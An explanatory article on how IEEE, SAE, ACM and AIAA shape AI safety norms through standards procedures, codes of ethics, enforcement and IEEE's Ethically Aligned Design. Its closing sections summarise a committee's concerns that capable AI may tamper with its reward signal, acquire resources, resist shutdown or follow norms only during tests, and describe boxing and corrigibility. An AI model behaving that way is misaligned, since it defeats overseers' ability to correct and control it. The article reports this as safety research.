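# How engineering professional societies have shaped AI safety norms and standards

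## What engineering societies are and what they can make

Engineering societies are membership bodies of engineers or computing professionals that set norms for their field. They hold conferences, publish research, train their members and write codes of ethics, and many also write the technical standards that manufacturers and regulators use. They were doing this long before artificial intelligence (AI) entered cars, aircraft and office software. They then applied the same tools to AI and became one source of AI safety norms, alongside governments, AI companies and academic researchers. IEEE, SAE, ACM and AIAA are four of the societies active in this area, and they differ a good deal in size and in what they produce.

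### Four societies

IEEE, which began as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the largest of these societies. IEEE (2025) reported that its membership had passed 500,000 for the first time. It describes its purpose as advancing technology for the benefit of humanity, and it does nearly everything a society can do, from journals and education to policy advice. Its standards work is run by a separate arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), which reports more than 2,360 standards and projects and over 35,000 participants. Projects still under development made up nearly half of the total in IEEE's slightly older *At a Glance* summary, which lists 1,144 active standards and more than 1,018 projects.

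SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, covers road vehicles and aircraft. *SAE International*, a profile on the website StandardsPortal.org, gives a figure of more than 200,000 people, but this includes volunteers and "related technical experts" as well as members, so it is not directly comparable with IEEE's figure. Standards are SAE's main product. More than 11,000 experts in over 800 committees maintain some 9,000 documents, including the well-known scale of driving automation levels. Companies supply much of the labour. *Return on Investment* (2024), an SAE International brochure for employers, puts the number of participating companies at over 5,000 and presents committee work as a way to spread engineering costs across the industry.

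The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has more than 100,000 members, over half of them outside the United States. ACM says it has 38 special interest groups, holds more than 170 conferences and symposia a year, recommends curricula to universities, and has policy bodies in Europe and North America that write statements and white papers for governments. It also has a code of ethics, but it does not list a programme for technical standards among its activities. ACM therefore influences AI mainly through what computing professionals learn, read and accept as good conduct.

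The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) is the smallest of the four. It reports nearly 30,000 individual members from 91 countries and more than 90 corporate members. It mostly brings specialists together and trains them, but it also writes standards. AIAA's *Standards* describes a programme accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. The two dozen or so committees on AIAA's list deal largely with space and test hardware, such as batteries, pressure vessels and wind tunnels. None has AI in its name, and the software committee has no chair. AIAA's *Standards Domains Outreach* lists autonomy among the growth areas for which the institute seeks volunteers to propose new projects.

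AIAA's contribution on AI so far has been to convene people. For its *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a task force from universities, industry and government agreed on two urgent gaps in autonomous flight: safety assurance and workforce training. The task force's training recommendations range from school classes to continuing education for working engineers. An annex lists existing standards and rules that developers should consult, all of them from SAE, other standards bodies and government agencies rather than AIAA. The institute has since set up a working group on AI applications. Aerospace America's *Framing AI in Aerospace at AIAA AVIATION Forum 2026* (2026) describes its approach as favouring a rubric or a set of guidelines over fixed directions on when to use AI.

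### Codes, standards, regulations and certificates

A code of ethics states what a society's members owe to the public, their employers and their colleagues. The society can discipline members who break the code, at most by expelling them, but it cannot discipline companies or non-member engineers.

A technical standard is a published, agreed document of requirements or recommended practices. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or a contract makes it binding. Within this family the societies grade their documents by strictness, and IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Development Process* (2022) gives three types:

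- Standards contain mandatory requirements. "Mandatory" here means that anyone who claims to follow the standard must meet them; making the claim remains a choice.
- Recommended practices present the procedures and positions that IEEE prefers.
- Guides suggest alternative approaches to good practice without clearly recommending one.

Societies differ in how they label their documents. AIAA defines a recommended practice as authoritative technical material that may become a standard once industry has applied and accepted it, so the term can also mark an early stage. SAE International also publishes information reports. Its aviation AI committee used this form in November 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2025), a taxonomy of AI in aviation. In its brochure for employers, SAE counts information reports as "standards", so a large total is weak evidence of how many documents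 contain requirements.

A regulation is a rule that a public authority makes under law and can enforce. Standards and regulations often overlap because a legislature or agency can adopt a society's document instead of writing its own technical rules. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is an early example. Thousands of boilers exploded in the United States and Europe during the nineteenth century, and most of the explosions drew only local attention. On 10 March 1905 an explosion levelled the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. ASME counts it among the most important failures that proved the need for boiler laws. The society conceived its code in 1911 and published the first edition, a single book of 114 small pages dated 1914, in 1915.

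Some manufacturers and users fought the code. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, several railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements for their own boilers, and John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, protested in 1914 against "state control of boiler design" and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. Parker was right about where the code was heading, and today 49 of the 50 US states and every Canadian province have adopted sections of it by law. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Accepted engineering practice and approved standards* shows the usual technique. It names the specific edition that the state adopts and treats conformity with that edition as prima facie evidence of accepted engineering practice, meaning evidence that stands unless someone rebuts it. A later ASME edition does not become law in Ohio until the state updates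 its rule.

ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code "outstanding", but its history of the code gives no accident rates from before and after. The case is therefore better evidence of how a voluntary document acquires legal force than of how many lives it saved. The code also had an advantage that much of AI safety lacks, because it addressed a familiar hazard that had already caused explosions.

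Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product, person or organisation meets stated requirements. An aviation authority certifies a product when it approves an aircraft design. IEEE certifies people through its CertifAIEd programme, whose professional certificate in AI ethics is based on four criteria (accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias). ASME certifies organisations when it approves companies to manufacture pressure parts. One kind of certification does not substitute for another. A developer with certified staff can still ship an unsafe product, because certifying the staff does not involve examining the product.

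Accreditation, one level above certification, is a finding that a certifier or similar body is competent to do its work. ANSI's accreditation of AIAA concerns the institute's work as a writer of standards and has no bearing on the safety of any aircraft. This term is also used loosely, as when ASME calls the manufacturers it approves "accredited" where others would call them certified.

### How IEEE makes a standard

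Societies describe their standards as the product of consensus. IEEE's procedure defines that word more narrowly and exactly than the usual sense that everybody agreed, and the detailed rules are in IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*.

Work on a standard begins when a group of people or companies sees a need for one. The group may meet for six months, and can extend that once by another six, before it must submit a project authorization request. The request sets out the proposed document's title, scope, purpose and need. If the IEEE SA Standards Board approves it, the project has four years to finish. After that, the project faces withdrawal unless it gets an extension.

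A working group writes the draft. Its meetings are open to all interested parties, and participants must disclose their employer and any other affiliation. Some projects use the individual method, in which participants are technical experts who represent themselves. Others use the entity method, in which participants are companies, universities or government bodies. Each participant has one vote under either method.

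The finished draft goes to a balloting group, which IEEE SA forms by open invitation. Individuals need membership of the Standards Association or must pay a fee for the ballot. Each voter declares an interest category, for example producer, user or general interest, and no category may make up more than one-third of the group. The first ballot lasts at least 30 days. Voters can approve, disapprove or abstain, and the draft has to clear three thresholds:

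- At least 75% of the group must return a ballot.
- Abstentions must stay below 30% of the ballots returned.
- At least 75% of the votes that count must approve. Approvals count, and so do disapprovals that come with comments. A bare "no" without a comment drops out of the calculation.

A draft can pass with the active support of about two-fifths of the balloting group. If 75 people in a group of 100 return a ballot and 22 of those abstain, 53 votes remain, and 40 approvals are enough even if the other 13 voters all object with comments. The rules also make it easier to stop a standard than to force one through. An interest category at its maximum of one-third cannot carry a draft alone, but if everybody votes and that third objects as a bloc, approval stops at 67% and the draft fails. The cap applies to interest categories, not employers, so several employees of one company may vote under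 the individual method. To keep one organisation from dominating, IEEE SA relies on disclosure of affiliations and on the supervising committee's duty to watch for dominance.

The working group, or part of it, must consider every comment and explain each rejection or revision in writing. It then sends the substantive changes and unresolved objections back to the voters in a recirculation ballot. This ballot lasts at least ten days, and voters may change their votes. Once approval has reached 75%, new comments may address only the changed text, anything the changes affect, and the passages still in dispute. A 60-day public review opens with the first ballot, and anyone may buy the draft and comment on it, but not vote. If some objections remain unresolved, IEEE SA says to proceed because of its "obligation to the majority" to publish quickly.

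Last, a review committee called RevCom examines the file to check whether the working group followed the process, then advises the Standards Board, which makes the final decision. RevCom does not judge technical content, which IEEE SA's *Gaining the Final Approval* says is the balloting group's job. When an appeal to the board raises a technical complaint, the board's officers likewise send it back to the commenting and balloting stages. An IEEE standard on AI therefore reflects the judgement of the people who chose to join the ballot, and no separate panel of experts has tested whether following it makes a system safer.

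An IEEE standard stays active for ten years after publication, then lapses unless a revision replaces it. For new technology whose concepts are still forming, IEEE also offers a trial-use standard, which goes through the same ballot but expires after three years, during which IEEE invites comments. AIAA outlines a similar procedure, in which a committee drafts a document, the public comments, the committee ballots, and ANSI may give final approval, making the document an American national standard.

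### What consensus gains and what it costs

*Standards Development* (2026), a promotional leaflet from IEEE SA, credits open consensus with faster markets and quicker adoption across borders, but gives no figures for either. A stronger argument starts from Parker's 1914 complaint. A competitor who believes that rivals wrote the rules will resist them, and a regulator will hesitate to put them into law. Balance between interests, disclosure of employers, written answers to objections and a right of appeal all give outsiders reasons to accept a standard they did not write. A voluntary standard depends on that acceptance until a law or contract makes it binding.

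Standards take a long time to produce. IEEE SA estimates that drafting takes six months to more than three years and the ballot another six months to more than a year, so a typical project needs between one year and more than four after authorisation. Work on a narrow subject can go faster. Mobility Engineering's *Latest Stories* reports that SAE took "just" ten months to produce a shared mobility standard that defines terms such as car and bicycle sharing. The delay matters more for AI than for boilers or cables because the systems may change while the committee is still drafting. AIAA's task force raised a related worry about government procurement, where officials fix requirements at the start of a programme that lasts many years. In its view, such processes "will not scale to the fast iteration of technologies like AI".

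Compromise also has a drawback, though it is harder to measure. A working group that needs 75% approval from producers, users and others has a reason to drop a requirement that a large minority would vote against, even if that requirement would do the most for safety.

### Other standards bodies, AI labs and alignment researchers

Several other organisations write or apply standards but are not membership societies of individual professionals. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national members and publish joint standards under the name ISO/IEC. ANSI holds the American seat at ISO (Slane, 2017, *AIAA and Space Standards*). CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, write standards that the European Commission requests in support of EU law. EUROCAE is a European association of aviation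 organisations that writes standards for aircraft electronics and related systems. RTCA does similar work in the United States, and its DO-178 is the main guidance on aircraft software. UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, is a group of organisations that tests and certifies products and publishes safety standards.

AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies or research groups that train general-purpose AI models. Alignment researchers study how to make capable AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend; some work inside the labs, others at universities and nonprofits. An engineer at a lab can belong to ACM or IEEE and be subject to its code of ethics, but the labs are not professional bodies, and a lab can adopt or rewrite its safety policy without a ballot or public review. Standards committees usually start from a product with a stated use, such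 as a braking system or a pressure vessel, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use. Much alignment research concerns what such a model would do in situations nobody specified in advance.

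## Codes of ethics and the duty to the public

A code of ethics covers an engineer who works on a general-purpose AI model even if no committee has written a standard for such models. Engineering codes commonly make public safety an engineer's first duty, ahead of the wishes of an employer or client. The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the American Society of Agricultural and Biological Engineers (ASABE) has the usual wording, under which engineers "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public". IEEE's code uses almost identical words and adds a promise to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment.

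This type of rule is often called a paramountcy clause. It settles which consideration takes priority in a conflict, but not how much risk is acceptable, and almost every useful machine carries some risk. An engineer who discovers that a brake controller fails in cold weather clearly has to speak up, even if the client wants to ship it. But the clause alone doesn't settle what the engineer should do if they suspect the controller might fail once in a hundred million journeys. In older fields, standards often set numerical limits, such as a minimum thickness for a boiler plate. AI has few such limits, so more depends on the engineer's judgement.

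### From the first codes to 2017

ACM adopted its first code in 1972, six years after it issued a set of guidelines, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. *Codes of Ethics*, an appendix to a 1997 computing textbook, summarises ACM's early canons. The first, on integrity, includes acting faithfully on behalf of employers and clients. The fifth and last covers human welfare, but members need only "consider" the public's health, privacy and general welfare, and nothing in the summary ranks the public above the client. The fifth canon's most specific guidance is on personal data, which members should minimise, secure and eventually dispose of.

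Codes of this period served the profession as well as the public. Writing about the code that replaced the canons, Anderson, Johnson and colleagues note that associations had traditionally used codes to establish their status as professions. Associations also used them to regulate members and so persuade the public that they deserved to regulate themselves.

In October 1992, ACM replaced its previous code with 24 imperatives, each phrased as a personal responsibility (ACM, 1992). According to *Making a Positive Impact*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the association dropped rules about specific technologies because they might become outdated, and it made education, rather than monitoring members, the code's main purpose. Both choices still affect how ACM deals with AI.

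In 1999 ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, a part of IEEE, issued a joint *Code of Ethics* for software engineers. It commits them to the health, safety and welfare of the public. The code has a short version for the aspirations and a full version for the details because, according to its preamble, details alone become "legalistic and tedious" and aspirations alone become "high-sounding but empty".

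An older version of IEEE's own code, which the same textbook summarises, made service to employers conditional on the rest of the code and required members to protect public safety and "speak out against abuses". IEEE (1990) later reduced the code to ten short promises. In November 2017 the IEEE board voted unanimously to reword the public safety clause and to add references to ethical design, sustainable development and "intelligent systems". Growing public interest in the ethics of AI was one reason. A further revision, IEEE (2020), groups the promises under three headings and includes one not to retaliate against people who report violations.

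The IEEE code of ethics refers to intelligent systems in a promise to improve people's understanding of what new technologies can do and what they mean for society. An IEEE member who builds an AI system therefore has a specific duty to help explain the technology, while the duty to make it safe comes from a general clause that also covers electrical transformers and pacemakers. IEEE put its detailed thinking on AI into a separate document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, which *Ethically Aligned Standards* (Havens, 2017) distinguished from a professional code of ethics.

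### How ACM wrote its rule for unpredictable systems

ACM went further than IEEE by writing guidance on the risks of machine learning into its code of ethics. By late 2016 its ethics committee had been fielding questions about AI, machine learning and robotics for several years. A task force led by Don Gotterbarn, an emeritus professor at East Tennessee State University, published three drafts for comment, and ACM's council adopted the final text on 22 June 2018. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Gotterbarn said the revision was meant to keep up with fields such as AI and cybersecurity and was not a response to the technology scandals then in the news.

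The key passage is the guidance to principle 2.5, on evaluating computer systems and their risks. Under the wording that ACM (2018) adopted, computing professionals should take "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate potential risks in machine learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess those risks frequently "as the system evolves in use", or they should not deploy it. The task force arrived at this wording in stages:

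| Version | Systems that need extraordinary care | Rule when risks are hard to predict | Reporting of dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | None named | None | "must" |
| Draft 2 | "self-changing systems" | Reassess "as the system develops", or do not deploy | "should" |
| Draft 3 | "self-changing systems" | Reassess "as the system evolves in use", or do not deploy | "should" |
| Final code | "machine learning systems" | As in Draft 3 | "must" |

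Some of these seemingly minor edits change what the rule covers. ACM's side-by-side comparison shows that Draft 2 applied to systems whose risks "are unpredictable", while Draft 3 applied to systems whose risks people cannot reliably predict. The later wording is broader because it also covers risks that are predictable in principle but that nobody can reliably predict today. The change from "develops" to "evolves in use" makes clear that reassessment continues after release.

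The switch to "machine learning systems" in the final text matters for current AI because it clearly covers models that learn during training and then stay fixed while people use them, as many do. A reader could have argued from the literal wording of Draft 3 that such a model does not change itself and so needs no extraordinary care.

The final code names machine learning, though only in the guidance to a general principle. This departs from the task force's stated policy. When members asked for principles specific to AI, the task force replied in Communications of the ACM that these were beyond the scope of a code for all computing professionals. It preferred to put guidance on particular technologies into supporting materials, which are easier to change. It repeated the point with Draft 3. Communications of the ACM's *ACM Code of Ethics* explains that the drafters deliberately left out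 specific technologies so that the language would also fit later ones.

Many commenters wanted the task force to define "harm" and "public good" precisely, and some found the second term so vague as to be meaningless. The task force declined, answering that social values change and that working out what such terms require is part of a professional's skill. Draft 3 also left room for judgment about obligations. It used "should" 76 times and "must" three times, because principles can conflict, and a person who "must" follow two incompatible principles would violate the code whatever they did. The final code uses "must" in only a few places, including the duty to report issues that might result in major risk.

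ACM's code also allows for work that is meant to cause harm. Some commenters thought the principle on avoiding harm ruled out military and police systems, and a government weapons designer asked whether the job inherently violated the code. In response, the task force added a clause requiring people who intentionally build harm into a system to ensure that the harm is ethically justified. According to a drafting note, the clause makes clear that the code does not prohibit defence work. Building an autonomous weapon is therefore compatible with the code's duty to the public, provided the builder can justify it.

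### Releasing a general-purpose model

An ACM member on an AI lab's evaluation team might have to advise on the release of a newly trained general-purpose model. The team has found no serious danger in the areas it tested, but it has not had time to test several others, and it knows that users often discover abilities that developers missed. The lab can offer the model through its own servers, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download.

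Under principle 2.5, the member must first decide whether the team can reliably predict the model's future risks, and on these facts it cannot. The guidance therefore allows deployment only if the lab frequently reassesses the risk. This is feasible if the lab runs the model on its own servers, where staff can monitor use, test the model again when people connect it to new tools, and restrict or withdraw access if they find a problem. Once the weights are public, the lab cannot see most of the use or recall the copies, so it could still assess the risk but could do little about any problems it found.

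Other parts of the code support the same conclusion. Principle 1.2 requires people who cause unintended harm to undo or mitigate it as far as possible, and a lab that cannot withdraw its model has fewer ways to do so. Principle 1.3 calls for full disclosure of a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties, so the lab would have to publish the list of areas it had not tested along with its good results.

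There is still a serious case for publishing the weights. Outside researchers could examine the model in ways they can't when they only have access through a server. ACM encourages review by peers and other affected people, and it wants technology to be as accessible as possible. A member could reasonably argue that thousands of independent testers will find dangers sooner than one overworked team.

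One of ACM's case studies involves a similar choice. A fictional medical researcher called Quinn has built a tool that links anonymised genetic results, clinical diagnoses and social media posts. Quinn finds a bug, worries that there are more, and suggests releasing the source code so that others can check it. ACM sees value in review but warns that public release carries unpredictable risks, because someone could use the tool to identify the people in the data. It advises Quinn to consult the ethics board first and to consider giving the code to reviewers on request, under restricted terms. The same reasoning favours giving selected outside testers access to the model before any decision on the weights.

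The code is less helpful when the only choice is whether to release on the lab's servers now or in three months. ACM does not define "frequent" or set a level of danger above which reassessment is no longer enough. Frequent checks work well against harms that build up gradually, such as biased loan decisions, but poorly against a harm that could be severe the first time it happens, because the damage may come before the first check. Two conscientious members could read the same sentence and disagree about whether to approve the release.

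Suppose the refusing member finds a specific danger and the lab's managers want to go ahead anyway. Under the ACM code, the member must report to "appropriate parties" any issues that might result in major risk, but the code does not identify those parties. If leaders fail to act, the member may need to "blow the whistle", but only after a careful assessment, because misguided reports can also do harm. The member may disclose confidential information that is evidence of a violation of the law or the code, but should disclose it only to appropriate authorities. Some countries may have no authority with power over AI models, which would make it hard to tell whom the member should approach.

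### What ACM can do to a member

ACM wrote its 2018 code for everyone who works in computing, including students, managers and teachers. However, ACM can enforce the code only against its members and, to some extent, people who take part in its events.

The only penalty under the 1992 code was expulsion. Gotterbarn told Xconomy that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members, but that "it didn't happen a lot". The task force wanted milder options, and ACM's enforcement procedures now also allow it to send a letter of admonishment, require counselling or community service, bar someone from its conferences or publications, or suspend them.

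A complaint must normally arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. If the chair of the ethics committee decides to pursue it, an inquiry follows, which should take no more than six months. If the member rejects the proposed remedy, ACM's council, or sometimes a panel of three council members, holds a hearing. The council must find it more likely than not that the violation occurred, and a decision needs the votes of three-quarters of all council members. The member can then appeal.

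These protections for the accused are reasonable, but they are poorly suited to disputes about a model release. The company would hold any evidence of a rushed safety test and would have no obligation to hand it over. The problem might surface long after the 180 days, and the chair would then decide whether to hear the complaint. ACM may also decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the matter, or if the matter is subject to legal action or a government investigation. A major AI accident would probably meet at least one of those conditions.

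ACM receives few complaints under its code of ethics. Communications of the ACM reported 5 to 10 a year since 2018, or at most about one for every 10,000 members. Of these, 2 to 5 a year were within scope and had enough evidence for an investigation. The ethics and plagiarism committee of ACM's publications board receives around 100 complaints a year, about 35 of which are actionable. The low number under the code is more likely due to how little outsiders can see of poor judgement about risk than to good behaviour by members. Plagiarism is easier to show because anyone can compare the two texts.

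Secrecy also limits any deterrent effect. ACM usually keeps its proceedings confidential, so other engineers rarely learn what conduct led to a penalty. In 2023 it consulted members on a policy of wider disclosure in serious cases, which it said went beyond what other professional societies do. A law firm that reviewed the draft warned of a significant risk of defamation claims.

The penalties affect academics most. Being barred from publishing with ACM or attending its conferences may damage a university researcher's career. An engineer at an AI lab loses much less, because the job doesn't require ACM membership. The procedures forbid retaliation against people who report violations in good faith, but that rule applies to members and does not stop an employer from dismissing a whistleblower.

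Gotterbarn treated enforcement as secondary. He wanted ACM to talk to companies and individuals about their decisions, and hoped the code would become part of the industry's "ethical ambience". He was encouraged that thousands of Google employees had protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. The protest shows that engineers can put pressure on an employer when they act together, but he offered no evidence that ACM's code had influenced the protesters. Cherri Pancake, then ACM's president, gave a more direct example in Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*. A young programmer had told ACM, "Now I know what to tell my boss" if the boss made a certain kind of request again. A code could plausibly work this way, since it is easier to refuse an instruction by citing a professional rule than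 a personal objection. But this is a single comment, made soon after the code was published, about a refusal that had not yet happened.

IEEE also relies heavily on education. Its Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT) scheduled the first annual IEEE Ethics Week for September 2026. SSIT's *Announcing IEEE Ethics Week 2026* (2026) lists the rapid deployment of generative AI as one reason for the event.

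### The licensing alternative

A licence would give a professional duty more force. Where the law reserves certain work for licensed engineers, an engineer who loses the licence loses the right to do that work, a far heavier penalty than losing a society membership. A licence can also strengthen an engineer's position against an employer, because the engineer can hold up a project that needs a licensed engineer's approval by refusing to give it.

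The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, wants to extend this model to autonomous vehicles. It holds that a licensed professional engineer must be involved in testing and deploying them, because they affect public health, safety and welfare. The safety argument could be right even though NSPE's members would gain work from such a rule.

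ACM refused to back the licensing of software engineers because it considered licensing premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. The objection has some force for AI, because a licensing exam needs a settled body of knowledge. Methods for testing general-purpose models are changing and specialists disagree about them, so examiners would struggle to write an exam on the subject, and an out-of-date one could give the public false confidence. But a licence could certify more modest things, such as knowledge of basic safety engineering and of the duty to report. ACM's position leaves its own code without the legal backing that codes have in licensed professions.

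### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made a broader criticism in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then, many statements on AI ethics had settled on a few principles similar to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because of four features of the profession, and that AI development lacks all four, so agreement on principles does not guarantee ethical AI. Each premise can be checked against the engineering codes.

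The first premise is that doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's recovery, and that doctors have fiduciary duties, meaning duties to act in the patient's interest. AI developers mostly work for companies, whose interests may conflict with those of users and the public. Defenders of the codes can reply that civil engineers also work for profit-making clients and still accept a paramount duty to the public, so a shared aim may not be essential. This is a fair reply, but civil engineers also work under building laws and, in many cases, licences, and it is difficult to say how much the duty would achieve without them.

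Mittelstadt's second premise is that medicine has had centuries to develop a shared idea of what a good doctor does, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines with different traditions. Computing has some history to draw on, since ACM's guidelines date from 1966. But ACM's 2018 code supports the premise, because it is meant for anyone who uses computing technology "in an impactful way", a group too varied to share the habits of a profession.

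According to the third premise, medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and review boards, and AI has none. ACM offers a four-step method for working through a case, in which users consider the people affected, analyse how the code applies, review the possible actions and evaluate the decision. It also publishes case studies and runs an advice column called "Ask an Ethicist". ACM therefore has methods, but its case studies cannot prove that using them leads to safer systems, because the cases are fictional examples for teaching people how to reason with the code.

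The fourth premise is that AI developers face no professional sanction equivalent to the licensing boards and malpractice suits that doctors face. ACM's enforcement record gives little reason to dispute this. Mittelstadt proposed licensing developers of high-risk AI and giving more attention to the ethics of organisations, since individual employees often have little control over what a company releases.

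Even if all four premises hold, they show only that principles cannot guarantee good conduct. Principles may still improve it, and medicine has its own failures despite having every feature on the list. Some of the four gaps are also harder to close than others. A professional society cannot create a fiduciary duty in law or shorten the time that a tradition takes to form, but it can develop and test methods. ACM's code already obliges computing professionals to ensure that someone develops a standard of care for systems that society has come to depend on, if no appropriate one exists.

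## IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and its chapter on superintelligence

IEEE devoted a book-length document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, to AI, whereas ACM covered machine learning in a few sentences of guidance for all computing professionals. One of the first draft's eight sections concerned future systems that might match or exceed human abilities in many fields, and alignment researchers wrote much of that section.

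Ethically Aligned Design comes from the IEEE Global Initiative, a programme on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems that IEEE launched in April 2016. IEEE lists the programme's two main outputs as successive versions of the document and ideas for new standards projects.

### Two drafts and a First Edition

IEEE released a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* for public comment on 13 December 2016, with contributions from more than a hundred people from universities, companies and government. Each committee wrote one section, which set out issues, gave background on each and proposed "candidate recommendations". The public comments filled more than two hundred pages. Many readers found the draft too Western, and IEEE's initiative agreed in the *Executive Summary* of the second draft, since most of its first hundred members came from North America and the European Union.

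The second draft followed in December 2017. By then the initiative had 250 members, including newcomers from China, Brazil and Iran, and the document had grown to thirteen sections. IEEE had intended to accept or review every comment on the first draft directly, but it received too many to do so. A working group on an IEEE standard would have had to answer them all.

In 2019 the initiative published the First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which has eleven chapters. The 2016 draft had named four general principles and the 2017 draft five. The First Edition has eight:

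- Human rights: systems respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights.
- Well-being: creators adopt increased human well-being as a primary criterion of success.
- Data agency: people can access their data, share it securely and keep control over their identity.
- Effectiveness: creators and operators provide evidence that a system works and is fit for its purpose.
- Transparency: people can always discover the basis of a particular decision.
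- Accountability: systems provide an unambiguous rationale for all their decisions.
- Awareness of misuse: creators guard against all potential misuses and risks of a system in operation.
- Competence: creators specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation requires, and operators adhere to it.

Nothing in the First Edition is mandatory, although seven of its eight principles use "shall", the verb that marks a requirement in an IEEE standard. (The transparency principle uses "should".) IEEE offers the document as guidance for governments, businesses and the public to consider, and adds that the views are those of the authors and not necessarily its own. The document also did not have to pass the ballot required for every IEEE standard. Its more direct route into engineering practice is the standards projects that the initiative inspired, which numbered three by the end of 2016 and eleven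 a year later.

Read literally, the accountability principle would rule out most of the AI models that people now use, because developers of large neural networks usually cannot give an unambiguous rationale for every output. An engineer who treats the principle as an ideal still has to decide how much explanation is enough, and the one-line principle provides no measure. The effectiveness principle is hard to apply to general-purpose models because a model can be judged "fit for its purpose" only if somebody has stated the purpose.

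### Who wrote the superintelligence chapter

The 2016 draft's section on superintelligence is titled "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". The committee used AGI to mean a system that performs at least as well as a human across several areas. Superintelligence commonly means a system far more capable than any human.

Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah chaired the committee. Bourgon was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Mallah worked at a software company and directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The other four members were Paul Christiano, Carrick Flynn, Bart Selman and Roman Yampolskiy. Christiano was then a doctoral student at the University of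 California, Berkeley, and later became a leading alignment researcher. Flynn was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Selman and Yampolskiy were computer scientists.

The chapter shows that IEEE was willing to publish alignment researchers' concerns under its name when many engineers thought them far-fetched. It is much weaker evidence that IEEE's members shared those concerns, since the initiative did not ask them to vote on the draft.

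In the same draft, the committee on embedding values took a different view of what it means to align a machine with human values. It proposed that designers identify the norms of the community where a system will work, build those norms in, and then evaluate whether the system's conduct fits them. On this view, the main difficulty is that values vary between communities and conflict with each other. A care robot might have to weigh a patient's privacy against a family's wish to be informed. The superintelligence committee was concerned with the more basic problem that developers may be unable to make a highly capable system reliably pursue any goal they choose. Solving one problem does not solve the other, since a perfect list of a hospital's norms is of little use if training produces a system that follows them only during tests.

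### Why capable systems might be dangerous

The committee began with objective functions, which are mathematical scores that systems are designed to maximise. These scores often capture only part of what the designers want. A flawed objective may do little damage in a weak system, but the committee argued that it becomes more dangerous as systems get better at optimising, act with more autonomy and work in more areas.

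The chapter took three examples of unsafe behavior from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A system may try to gain control of the channel that delivers its reward, for example by tampering with the sensor that measures its performance. It may fail when conditions differ from those in training. Or it may explore unsafely, trying a harmful action to learn its effects.

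The committee's more controversial claim was that sufficiently capable systems are likely to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their objective explicitly discourages it. The committee called these aims "convergent instrumental subgoals". Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a system usually can't reach its goal once somebody has switched it off. The committee relied on theoretical arguments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The conclusion depends on the system planning towards a fairly stable goal over a long period, so it applies better to an agent that works unsupervised for days than to a program that answers one question and stops.

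### Recommendations for research teams

The committee wanted teams to put much more effort into safety as capabilities grow, and to develop a "safety mindset". It borrowed this idea from the computer security specialist Bruce Schneier, who had described a habit of asking how someone could make any system fail. It also asked all AI research teams to contribute to safety research and pursue four more specific goals.

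One recommendation was transparency. Teams should build and share tools for inspecting and debugging advanced systems, and should understand a system well enough to be sure that it will avoid the failures above, even if its abilities increase rapidly or it moves from a small test environment into the wider world. The First Edition's transparency principle is easier to meet, since it requires that people can discover the basis of a particular decision. Such a record helps an investigator after an accident, but the committee wanted developers to predict behaviour in situations that had not yet arisen, which matters most when the first failure could be catastrophic.

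Teams should also develop secure environments for testing systems that might be unsafe, including methods for "boxing" a system, or isolating it from the outside world. They should ensure that systems fail gracefully when faced with hostile inputs, data unlike anything in training, or a sudden gain in their own capability. Designers of aircraft and power stations plan for problems like the first two, such as sabotage and unusual conditions. The third has no close equivalent in their work, because aircraft and power stations do not become more capable while in service.

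The final goal was corrigibility, a term the committee took from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible system helps its operators shut it down or modify it, or at least does not resist. Engineers have long fitted machines with emergency stops, but a stop button on a lathe works partly because the lathe cannot plan around it. If the argument about self-preservation is right, a capable AI system could have a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button, so providing one is not enough. The committee cited early research on corrigibility but did not offer a design that achieves it.

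### Safe by design

The committee also argued that developers may find it hard to add safety to a capable system after building it. It compared AI development with natural selection, which produced brains through many small improvements. Brains work well but are very hard to understand, and redesigning one so that people could trust it with unlimited power would be a huge engineering task. AI systems produced by brute-force search might be similarly hard to align, while at the other extreme one can imagine systems that are fully rational and understandable. The committee expected real systems to fall in between, and gave gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors, as an example of the search-like part of their development. Developers train today's large models this way, which places them towards the difficult end of the committee's range.

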